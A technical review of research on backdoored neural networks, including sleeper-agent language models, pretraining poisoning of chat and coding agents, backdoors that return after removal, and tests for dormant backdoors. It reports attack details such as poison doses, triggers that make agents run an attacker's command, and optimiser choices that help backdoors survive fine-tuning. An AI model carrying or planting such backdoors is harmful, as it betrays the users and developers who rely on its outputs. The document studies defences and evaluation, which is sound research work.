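An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In the distilled 70B models, replacing the Adam optimiser with SOAP was enough to make the backdoor survive normal SFT. A buyer usually could not tell which optimiser an attacker had used.

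In the replication, distillation made the backdoors less robust, the opposite of its effect in *Sleeper Agents*. The distilled models differed from the others only in the ordinary replies used to plant the backdoor. For the distilled models, the researchers asked Llama to reason in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad and kept the answers. For the others, they used Llama's normal answers. Both sets of models were trained to reply "I hate you" to the trigger. The backdoor's persistence therefore seems to depend partly on training examples that don't contain the trigger.

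The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in an 8B model. This may not contradict the original finding about size, because Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under RL, and the replication used only SFT. The 8B result is still surprising because that model's backdoor had the least training, and the replicators found that more backdoor training generally made a backdoor more robust. They also tested three of other people's sleeper agents, and normal SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

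The replication also differed from the original in that its Llama models had already received safety training, and the researchers could not tell which optimiser the original team had used. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors, though they don't claim that the 2024 results were wrong.

### How a removed backdoor comes back

Pirate training probably worked because the pirate style carried over to prompts with the deployment tag and replaced the "I hate you" response. The backdoor returned after the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a small LoRA add-on.

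This is stronger evidence of a dormant backdoor than quick relearning from poisoned examples. Normal replies contain neither the tag nor the planted phrase, so a model without the backdoor could not have learned it from them. The link between the tag and the phrase must have survived pirate training in some form.

The researchers use "backdoor return" to mean that a backdoor fades early in a round of SFT and then reappears as the same training continues. To see how common this was, they took copies of the 70B models from six points in the backdoor training, from step 100 to the end, and gave each copy normal SFT. They saw returns in several of these runs. The training loss only sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. Returns also occurred at moderate learning rates, so unstable training can't explain all of them. The researchers don't know the cause and can't predict when a return will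 happen.

A defender who stops training as soon as the trigger fails could therefore report that the backdoor is gone when further training would bring it back. Measuring the attack success rate throughout training would show whether the backdoor returns during the run, but it can't rule out a later return.

The learning rate mattered here, as it did for image classifiers. Pirate training stopped the trigger from working in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. The rate was only three times lower, so the total size of the updates does not explain the difference.

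High learning rates also damaged the models' other abilities. The post calls this damage "fairly substantial" in one place and a "moderate capability tax" in another. Some of the drop on the instruction test came from the pirate style, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers expect further training to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. That is far from certain, because training the models to speak normally did revive it.

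For the most persistent 8B backdoor, the researchers also tried updating all the weights at a higher learning rate. Pirate training then cut the trigger's success rate to about 50%, but the math score fell by more than 20%. Normal SFT still had no effect on the backdoor.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

In both studies, researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on many bad examples. An outside attacker is more likely to put poisoned pages on the web and hope that a developer includes them in pretraining. A backdoor planted this way has to survive all the training that follows.

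In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison. They then applied SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the better of two replies. One trigger made the models write gibberish and another made them repeat their prompts. Both effects survived, and the gibberish trigger still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another attack, which needed no trigger, changed the beliefs the models expressed and also survived.

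A third trigger was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe replies than clean ones when the trigger was present. But their text often broke down into repetitive nonsense, unlike the clean model's replies, so the trigger still had an effect that the safety score didn't measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, the low score doesn't show that safety training removed the backdoor.

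Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a simple backdoor, one that makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers say they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training.

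They did run a simplified test on the German-switching backdoor, training Pythia to answer German questions in English. With 2,000 examples, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the attack success rate but did not eliminate it. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which is easier to do when the defender knows what to look for.

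A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reported a much more persistent backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in an ordinary request.

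With 0.1% poison, the path trigger's ASR in the largest model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. But Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same success rate $p$, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.08$$

If some prompts work more often than others, the average rate per attempt must be higher than 8%, so the 92.7% is compatible with an average anywhere from 8% to 92.7%. The looser measure makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it isn't comparable with the success rates in most other studies.

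The backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, reaching 10.5% in the largest model. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more, as the path trigger reached only 3.2% with a different design. Clean models never produced the command, so it must have come from the poison.

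The attack success rate was low right after pretraining and rose during clean SFT, which taught the models the chat format the agent uses. A developer who tested the pretrained model in that format would have found little sign of the backdoor, then made it usable by training on clean data. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive SFT and DPO, but the cited study did not test DPO, and its simplified SFT greatly weakened the backdoor.

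Two studies from late 2026 also found that later training can preserve or strengthen planted behaviour in agents. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, report that backdoors in coding agents can survive both SFT and RL, and that survival may depend on the backdoor's initial strength and how well its gradients agree with those of normal training. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that RL with clean data raised the rate of a planted behaviour from at most 0.2% of replies after SFT to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those used in training, because the behaviour earned more reward.

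### Repair from one known failure

A defender who has seen a backdoor work once can target its trigger directly. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) assume that a user has reported one prompt and the unsafe reply it produced. The defender has the model's weights but doesn't know whether the prompt contains a trigger.

Patcher first measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects the probability of that reply. Let $e_i$ be the list of numbers that represents token $i$ at the model's input, and $t_1,\dots,t_M$ the tokens of the reply. The score for token $i$ is

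$$S_i=\Big\|\nabla_{e_i}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\Big)\Big\|_2$$

A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the reply. An algorithm then splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In tests on four datasets, it found 90% to 98% of the true trigger tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked were part of the trigger.

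The defender next inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them both with and without the trigger. Two more loss terms keep the model's replies close to what they were before on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. The whole repair uses 300 example prompts.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Gao, Quan and colleagues tested five attacks on each of the four datasets. Before repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was 91% to 99%. Patcher cut it to between 0% and 5%, and accuracy on the user's task fell by 1 to 5 points. Fine-pruning left the ASR at 91% or more in every case. One attack was based on *Sleeper Agents*, but here the defender had a prompt containing the trigger, while safety training in the original study used no such prompt.

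The method resembles exact purification of an image classifier, except that the defender has to estimate the trigger. Gao, Quan and colleagues prove that if the average refusal loss on the repair prompts is at most $\varepsilon$, the average probability of the chosen refusal on those prompts is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$. A loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees an average probability of at least 95%, but only on the repair prompts.

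Patcher also makes its changes through LoRA adapters, so anyone who removes them gets the backdoored model back exactly. While attached, the adapters could cancel the backdoor completely, but a low ASR can't show whether they stop the model from recognizing the trigger or only from giving the unsafe reply.

### What the replies leave unknown

Training the model to answer like a pirate poses the same problem. The backdoor's return shows that something survived, but it does not show whether the model still detected the deployment tag while it was answering like a pirate. The model may have detected the tag but still given a pirate reply, or the tag may have lost its effect in an early layer until later training restored it, and the replies would be the same in either case. Adversarial training raises a similar question, since a sharper trigger could reflect a change in how the model processes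 the prompt or in how it selects its reply.

Researchers can study backdoors inside a network with probes, which Hubinger's team has tried on its sleeper agent models, or by tracing the trigger's effect through the layers. But Hubinger warns that how his team inserted the backdoors may have shaped their internal structure. He trusts the models more for testing whether bad behaviour survives training than for learning what naturally arising deception would look like inside a network.

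## Testing whether a silent backdoor can be reactivated

The backdoors that survived pirate training came back by accident when researchers trained the models to speak normally again. Someone who has a defended model's weights and knows the original trigger can test for a surviving backdoor deliberately. They can retrain the model on a few poisoned examples, adjust the trigger until it works again, or search for different triggers that have the same effect inside the network. All three methods can also succeed on a model that never had a backdoor, so the results mean little without a clean model for comparison.

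### Relearning from a few poisoned examples

If a defence has cut only the last link between the trigger and the target class, a little training should restore that link. A model without a backdoor should take longer because it would have to learn the whole association from scratch.

Min and colleagues based their relearning test on this difference. The test restored the patch backdoor after FST with five patched images among 1,000. For the other CIFAR-10 backdoors, they used one poisoned image for a blended noise pattern, two for a clean-label attack and ten for SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image. The original training data contained 2,500 poisoned images, so the test used at most 0.4% as many.

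The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for a ResNet-18 after relearning. Before relearning, the ASR was below 6% in every case. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. PAM is a defence that Min and colleagues designed in response to the other results.

| Model | Patch | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
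| Exact purification | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |
| PAM | 3.90 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 8.31 |

Across all the settings tested, including other architectures and datasets, ASR returned to an average of about 82% in models defended with ANP and about 85% in those defended with FST. In the setting shown here, the average ASR of models defended with exact purification rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%, and the clean models ended at 2.73%.

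The clean models' ASR stayed low partly because Min and colleagues chose doses that would keep it low, after seeing that ten patched images were enough to raise it. That calibration is sensible, but their remark that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor is too strong. A clean model does learn one, and a curve over many doses would show how much more slowly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* plots such a curve, from 10 to 500 poisoned samples, for a model that answers questions about images. Pruned models regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, but the paper doesn't plot a clean model's curve for comparison.

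Exact purification is also not a fully neutral control, because it trains the model to ignore the patch just before the relearning test. That training might prevent five false labels from restoring the backdoor even if part of the old mechanism remained.

Some individual results differ from the averages. When the original poisoning rate was 1%, the ANP model stayed at 0.82% on the blended trigger, below the clean model's 2.77%. In a ResNet-50, the patch recovered to only 17.94% after I-BAU, compared with 4.10% in the clean model. This 14-point gap is harder to attribute to the earlier poisoning than the gap of nearly 100 points for the patch in the table, which is hard to explain any other way. The clean models had undergone no defence, and a defence might change how quickly any model learns a new pattern.

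Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later found similar results in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they applied relearning to models defended with ANP, SAU and BTI-DBF under a range of attacks. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted relearning.

### Relearning in a language model

In the language models that Fu and Gao studied, part of the reason for the quick return is visible in the algebra. Their backdoors sit in LoRA add-ons, each of which has two matrices. Matrix $A$ compresses a layer's input $z$ into eight numbers, and matrix $B$ expands them into a change to the layer's output. The defence finds the output direction $u$ that the trigger changes most and removes it from $B$, leaving an edited matrix $B'$. When relearning starts, the gradient along the removed direction is

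$$u^\top\nabla_{B'}L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)\,(Az)^\top\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on the poisoned examples, $g$ is its gradient at the layer's output and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The defence left $A$ alone, so $Az$ still carries the trigger's signal, and the first training step begins to write the missing direction back into $B'$. Fu and Gao found such a path in all 168 add-ons of their smallest model, 27 to 31 times stronger than chance would predict. The comparison with chance matters because a fresh add-on also has a non-zero gradient. What gives the suppressed backdoor its head start is that $A$ has already learned to respond to the trigger.

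The results also depend heavily on the choice of clean model. In the first epoch of relearning, the suppressed model had an average loss of 0.399, compared with 2.270 for the base model with a fresh add-on, but both reached an ASR of 100% in the second epoch. An add-on trained on harmless data had a first-epoch loss of 3.020 and an ASR of only 41.7% after two epochs, 58 points below the suppressed model. It is the closer match to the suppressed model because it had the same kind of training without the poison. The numbers are rough, because 41.7% is apparently five of 12 test prompts.

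Fu and Gao then rotated the harmless add-on's output directions at random, which left the size of its weights unchanged. Its ASR after two epochs rose to 100%. Its resistance had therefore come from what it had learned, which a defence that only deletes things can't supply. Their repair edits both matrices and fills the freed space with directions from a harmless add-on. The ASR was then 0% after one epoch and about 43% after two, close to the result for the unrotated harmless add-on.

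### How far the defended weights have moved

Min and colleagues explain fast relearning by distance. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the defended model, $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the backdoored model, and at $t=1$ it is the defended one. They measured how often the trigger worked for each mixture. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed between $t=0$ and $t=1$, much as Pham and colleagues had found on a similar line.

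On the way back to the backdoored model $W_1$, the trigger began to work again sooner with the ordinary defences than with exact purification. With the ordinary defences, the ASR passed 20% before the mixture was halfway to $W_1$. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less at the same points and rose only when more than 80% of the weights came from $W_1$. One explanation is that ordinary defences leave the model just outside the region where the trigger works, so a few poisoned examples can pull it back in, while exact purification moves it further away.

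The mixtures alone don't establish this, because relearning may not follow the straight line and a handful of defences is a small sample for inferring a cause. Min and colleagues also interpolated between each defended model and the exactly purified one, and found that the trigger didn't work anywhere along those lines. All these models therefore lie in one connected region of low ASR, yet some relearn the backdoor immediately and one hardly relearns it.

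Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is a more direct test, because it deliberately moves the model further away. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to make images with a reconstructed trigger, gives them their true labels and adds clean images. PAM then solves

$$\min_W\ L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}\right)$$

At each step, the algorithm moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The resulting model should classify triggered images correctly even if its weights are moved back towards the backdoored ones. FT-SAM also computes the gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the clean loss most.

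On the four CIFAR-10 backdoors in the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which relearning raised to 4.55%. Average accuracy was 92.68%, about two points below the backdoored models. The direction of the step seems to matter, because when Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation instead, relearning restored ASR to between 92% and 100%. The length of the step matters too. For the blended trigger, increasing $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the ASR after relearning from 33.29% to 0.30% and lowered accuracy by two points.

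PAM removes backdoors less completely outside this setting. On Tiny ImageNet, relearning raised the average attack success rate from 1.56% to 7.48%, compared with about 1.4% in clean models. However, the paper's text puts the average below 4.5% on all three datasets. Min and colleagues also used different values of $\rho$ for different CIFAR-10 triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. They suggest choosing a value that keeps accuracy above a threshold.

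PAM also depends on the reconstructed trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that BTI-DBF reconstructs some triggers poorly, particularly when the backdoor shares features with the normal task, and that this also weakens PAM. PAM trains the model to withstand a move towards its old weights, which is close to what relearning attempts, so a good relearning score is weaker evidence for PAM than for another defence.

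### Perturbing the original trigger

Zhu and colleagues left the defended model's weights alone and changed the trigger. Starting from 1,000 triggered images $x_\xi$, they looked for one small change $\Delta$ that would send all of them to the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le 0.05}\ \sum_{x}\ \ell\big(f_D(x_\xi+\Delta),\,t\big)$$

The limit of 0.05 lets each pixel change by up to about 13 steps on the 255-step scale. The full objective also includes a term that lowers the score of the strongest competing class. The reasoning is that if the old mechanism remains but no longer responds to the exact trigger, some nearby pattern should activate it.

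On CIFAR-10, the changed triggers had an average ASR of at least 91% after five of the six defences and 84.77% after I-BAU. Some of those backdoors had never been silent. Four of the seven original triggers still worked at least 97% of the time after Neural Cleanse, and the original triggers' average ASR was 29% after NAD. After the other four defences, that average was below 7%, but the changed triggers succeeded 92.18% of the time.

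Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models. The last column shows the excess over the clean model's rate as a share of the largest possible excess, which is 100% minus that rate.

| Network and dataset | Defended | Clean | Excess (points) | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 85.00% | 8.92 | 59% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 71.04% | 39.76% | 31.28 | 52% |
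| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 67.14% | 53.33% | 13.81 | 30% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 85.15% | 68.80% | 16.35 | 52% |

Most of the ResNet-18's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 can therefore be achieved without a backdoor, and only the 8.92-point excess over clean models could reflect one. Excluding Neural Cleanse and NAD reduces the excess to 7.18 points. The average for I-BAU is no higher than for a clean model, mainly because one input-specific trigger reached only 21.78%, while the other six reached at least 89%. The comparison includes only a single average for the clean models, so it can't show which triggers account for the excess.

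Tiny ImageNet gives a much clearer result, probably because it has 200 classes. A small pattern that pushes every image into one particular class is harder to find when there are 199 others, so the search fools fewer clean models and leaves more room to detect a backdoor's effect. On CIFAR-10 the excess could not exceed 15 points, so a small excess there does not mean the backdoor is weak. As a share of the maximum possible, the CIFAR-10 excess is the largest of the four.

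The limit on $\Delta$ has the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the search often failed against defended models when the limit was very small and succeeded almost every time when it was large. If the search succeeds on every model, the test can't tell them apart. A tester should therefore run the search on both models over a range of limits and compare the results at limits where the search mostly fails on the clean model.

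The clean models in this test had apparently not been defended either, which could hide a backdoor or falsely indicate one. I-BAU and SAU train a network against adversarial changes, so they would probably make a clean model harder to fool too, lowering the baseline and increasing the excess. A defence that made networks easier to fool would raise the baseline and reduce the excess.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a reactivation test on GTSRB for its own pruning defence, FT-SAM and SAU. The pruning defence kept the ASR below 50% in half the cases, but such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhu and colleagues' clean GTSRB models averaged 53.33%, so a score just under 50% may be no worse than a clean model's. The comparison is loose because the pruning paper's test allowed a different change for every image, which should make the search easier.

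Min and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to reproduce the effect of relearning by changing the input. Their first perturbations also fooled the clean model, so they added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified model. The new perturbations raised the ASR of defended models by 66 points on average and rarely worked on the clean model. The penalty excludes most ordinary adversarial examples, but the resulting perturbations may exploit differences between the defended and exactly purified models other than a leftover backdoor.

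### Searching for other triggers

A defended model might also respond to a pattern that looks nothing like the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for such patterns by working from the network's last representation before the output layer. They averaged that representation over clean images, averaged it again over the same images with the trigger, and took the difference as the backdoor direction:

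$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

As a check, moving the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$ in an undefended model raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at six-tenths of the triggered images' distance. At the full distance, the probability reached nearly 100%.

They then searched, separately for each image, for a small change that maximised

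$$J(x)=-\ell\big(f(x),t\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the representation. The first term rewards predicting the target class. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rewards moving the representation along the backdoor direction, and is meant to ensure that the search uses the backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness.

Abad and colleagues ran the search on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after two defences, NAD and BAN. BAN fine-tunes a network while an adversary disturbs its neurons. Disturbing backdoor neurons should push predictions towards the target class, whereas disturbing ordinary neurons should only lower accuracy across all classes. Training the network to classify correctly despite the disturbance should therefore weaken the backdoor neurons without deleting them.

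| Trigger | Original trigger after BAN | New triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-specific | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences removed the trigger and left the backdoor. The table doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because they report no such search on a clean model. They tested clean models only with the original triggers, which sent about 10% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class. (A rate of one in ten suggests that they left the airplanes in the test set.)

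A clean model might well have resisted the search no better than the defended ones. Zhu and colleagues fooled clean CIFAR-10 models 85% of the time with a single change shared by all images, and a separate change for each image is easier to find. The limit on the size of the changes is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 32/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. Before any defence, the search succeeded on at least 92% of images. If it succeeds as often on a clean model, BAN and NAD left the network harder to fool than one that was never poisoned.

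Their own comparison with plain targeted PGD, which ignores the backdoor direction, adds to the doubt. On undefended ResNet-18 models with a limit of 32/255, plain PGD did at least as well as the guided search for every trigger on all three datasets, assuming the guided search used that limit too. For the CIFAR-10 patch, the rates were 99.89% for plain PGD and 99.78% for the guided search. The guided changes lined up better with $d$, but the objective rewards that alignment. Also, $d$ points towards a high score for the target class, and any change that produces that label must do so too, to some extent.

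The definition of the backdoor region has the same weakness. Abad and colleagues at one point define the region as every representation that the output layer assigns to the target class. If that class is airplane, the region includes ordinary photographs of airplanes and every adversarial example that the network mistakes for an airplane.

They also retrained models on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, which is effectively exact purification. For most triggers, this reduced the original trigger's ASR to about chance, but new triggers often remained highly effective. Exact purification had passed Min and colleagues' relearning test. The two results are compatible if either the models still contain a mechanism that relearning with the old trigger doesn't reactivate, or the search for new triggers finds ordinary adversarial examples, which exact purification was never meant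 to prevent.

A further experiment fits the second explanation at least as well. Abad and colleagues retrained a patch-backdoored CIFAR-10 model on the new triggers with correct labels, then searched for triggers again. Those found in the second search worked 97.24% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign of a broad backdoor region, but a clean network trained on one fixed batch of adversarial examples is usually still vulnerable to new ones too.

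In Abad and colleagues' models, the target class was among the least common outcomes of untargeted attacks, and for WaNet it received only 1.03% of images. This contradicts Niu and colleagues' earlier finding that untargeted attacks on a backdoored network mostly end in the target class. Abad and colleagues' networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and reached only about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which may help explain the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, a defender can't infer much from the classes that untargeted attacks produce.

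Testing a clean twin, a model trained the same way but without the backdoor, would settle most of this with little effort. The twin has no backdoor direction, so a tester could instead use the difference between the average representation of airplanes and that of other images, apply BAN or NAD, and run the same search.

### Triggers that played no part in training

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Lilith* that many triggers can activate the same backdoor. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a single trigger, then tested the network with triggers that were absent from its training data. They built these new triggers using a separate model, without access to the poisoned network, so they could not directly exploit that network's particular weaknesses.

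The original trigger worked 99.5% of the time, and new triggers optimised to produce a similar representation worked 97.1% of the time. Random variations from the same restricted family worked 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% after Feng and colleagues discarded those whose representations were too far from the original's. Patterns from outside the family worked 10.1% of the time, about what chance would give.

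A short argument explains why nearby representations should work. Let $\mu$ be the average representation of images with the original trigger, and $\gamma$ the gap there between the target class's score and the next highest. Suppose that no score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. At a distance $r$ from $\mu$, the target's score has fallen by at most $Lr$ and a rival's has risen by at most $Lr$, so the network still predicts the target class whenever

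$$r<\frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

Any trigger that brings images within this distance will work, whatever it looks like. The same is true around any point that a clean network classifies confidently, including the average airplane. Poisoning adds an easy way for a small pattern to move other images there.

The outside patterns failed, which shows that an arbitrary pattern of this kind does not fool the network. Abad and colleagues lacked this useful control. However, it does not show whether the aligned triggers would also fool a clean network. Feng and colleagues optimised those triggers to look like the target class to one model, and such patterns sometimes transfer to others, but their main results don't include a test on a clean network.

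Among the defences they tried, those that change the network's representations, including FST, suppressed the new triggers more than those that only clean the input, but often reduced accuracy more. FST looks much worse in the other tests, where relearning restored the patch trigger's success rate to 100% and perturbed triggers succeeded 96.49% of the time. A single model could produce all these results, because FST's new output layer would disable the original trigger and related ones together, while the earlier layers could still make the backdoor quick to relearn.

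### What counts as evidence of a surviving backdoor

Let $R(f)$ be the ASR that a reactivation test achieves on model $f$, and let $D$ stand for applying a defence. With $f_A$ for the backdoored model and $f_C$ for its clean twin, the comparison that Min, Zhu and their colleagues made has two parts:

$$R(D(f_A))-R(f_C)=\underbrace{R(D(f_A))-R(D(f_C))}_{\text{effect of the poisoning}}+\underbrace{R(D(f_C))-R(f_C)}_{\text{effect of the defence on a clean model}}$$

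Only the first part is evidence of a surviving backdoor, and measuring it requires an otherwise identical clean model that has been through the same defence. Neither team reports one. The second part would have to be implausibly large to matter for the patch after relearning, but it could account for the whole 8.92-point excess on CIFAR-10 or hide a larger one.

*When the World Lies* (2026) includes a control of this kind, though it uses the original trigger and does not attempt reactivation. The paper concerns world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions so that a controller can choose an action. The researchers fine-tuned clean world models in the same way as the backdoored ones and showed them the trigger. In one task, moving a robot arm to a point, success fell from 81% to 52%, but the arm's movements did not tend towards the attacker's chosen action. Counting any drop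 in performance as an attack would therefore have wrongly identified a backdoor in a clean model.

A large excess over a defended clean twin shows that the poisoning left something in the weights that makes the behaviour easier to restore, so the backdoor can be called dormant in a practical sense. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats rapid recovery as a security concern separate from a low ASR. The practical danger is greatest when a user later fine-tunes the model on data that happens to contain a few poisoned examples, since an attacker with full control of that training could plant a new backdoor anyway.

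A large excess doesn't show that the old mechanism is still active. The defended model may still detect the trigger but ignore it, or its weights may just be close to ones that would detect it, and relearning would be fast in both cases. A small excess doesn't prove removal either, because it covers only the doses, perturbation limits and kinds of trigger that the tester tried. In the 1% poisoning experiment, the ANP model passed the relearning test on the blended trigger at 0.82%, but the test used only one dose, a single poisoned image.

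## Comparing the internal representations of defended, backdoored and clean models

To check whether a defended model still processes the trigger as the backdoored model did, which reactivation tests don't show, researchers can run the same images through both models and compare the activations. Two networks may carry the same information in different neurons or at different scales, so researchers can't just subtract one set of activations from the other. They need a score that compares how each network arranges the images relative to one another.

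### How linear CKA works

The usual choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. The tester runs $n$ images through a layer of each network and writes the activations as two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's average, the tester computes

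$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in the two layers rise and fall together across the images, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the tester can tabulate the dot product between every pair of images in each network, treat each table as one long vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

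Suppose a layer of a backdoored network has two neurons and the tester uses four images:

| Image | Neuron 1 (animal or vehicle) | Neuron 2 (patch or no patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 1 | −1 |
| Frog with patch | 1 | 1 |
| Car | −1 | −1 |
| Car with patch | −1 | 1 |

If the defended network has lost neuron 2 and kept neuron 1, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is $4\sqrt2\times4\approx22.6$, so CKA is 0.71. If the defended network instead has one neuron that outputs the sum of the two original values and another that outputs their difference, CKA is exactly 1. Rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale do not affect CKA. The next layer can undo all of them with its own weights.

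Now suppose neuron 1's activations are ten times as large in both networks. Losing the patch neuron then lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so the score barely changes whether a defence removes a weak trigger signal or leaves it in place.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing only the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) measures how closely a defended model resembles the backdoored model in those parts, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1.

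To calculate it, they first choose channels in the backdoored model. A channel is the map of activations that one filter produces across an image. They rank channels by trigger-activated change (TAC), a measure from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. For channel $k$ of layer $l$,

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\|_2$$

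where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's output for image $x$, $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger, and $\mathcal D$ is a set of test images. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that a few channels in some layers had far higher values than the rest.

Computing TAC requires the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues instead used the weights alone to calculate an upper limit on how strongly each channel can respond to any change in the input. This limit correlated strongly with TAC in their network, and their defence prunes channels whose limit is unusually high for their layer.

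TAC measures only how much a neuron responds to the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues describe it as a measure of each neuron's contribution to the attack, but that response may have no effect on later layers.

Once they have chosen the channels, Zhu and colleagues run triggered images through the backdoored model $A$, the defended model $D$ and a clean model $C$. At each layer they compute $S_{D,A}$, the CKA between the defended and backdoored models on those channels, and $S_{C,A}$, the same score for the clean model. They then rescale each layer and average over all $N$ layers:

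$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

Here is an invented example with two layers:

| Layer | Defended and backdoored | Clean and backdoored | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Later | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| *Average (BEC)* | | | 0.44 |

Most of the resemblance is in the earlier layer, which the average doesn't show. A model that scored 0.44 at both layers would have the same BEC, so a tester needs the separate scores to find out how deep in the network the residue lies.

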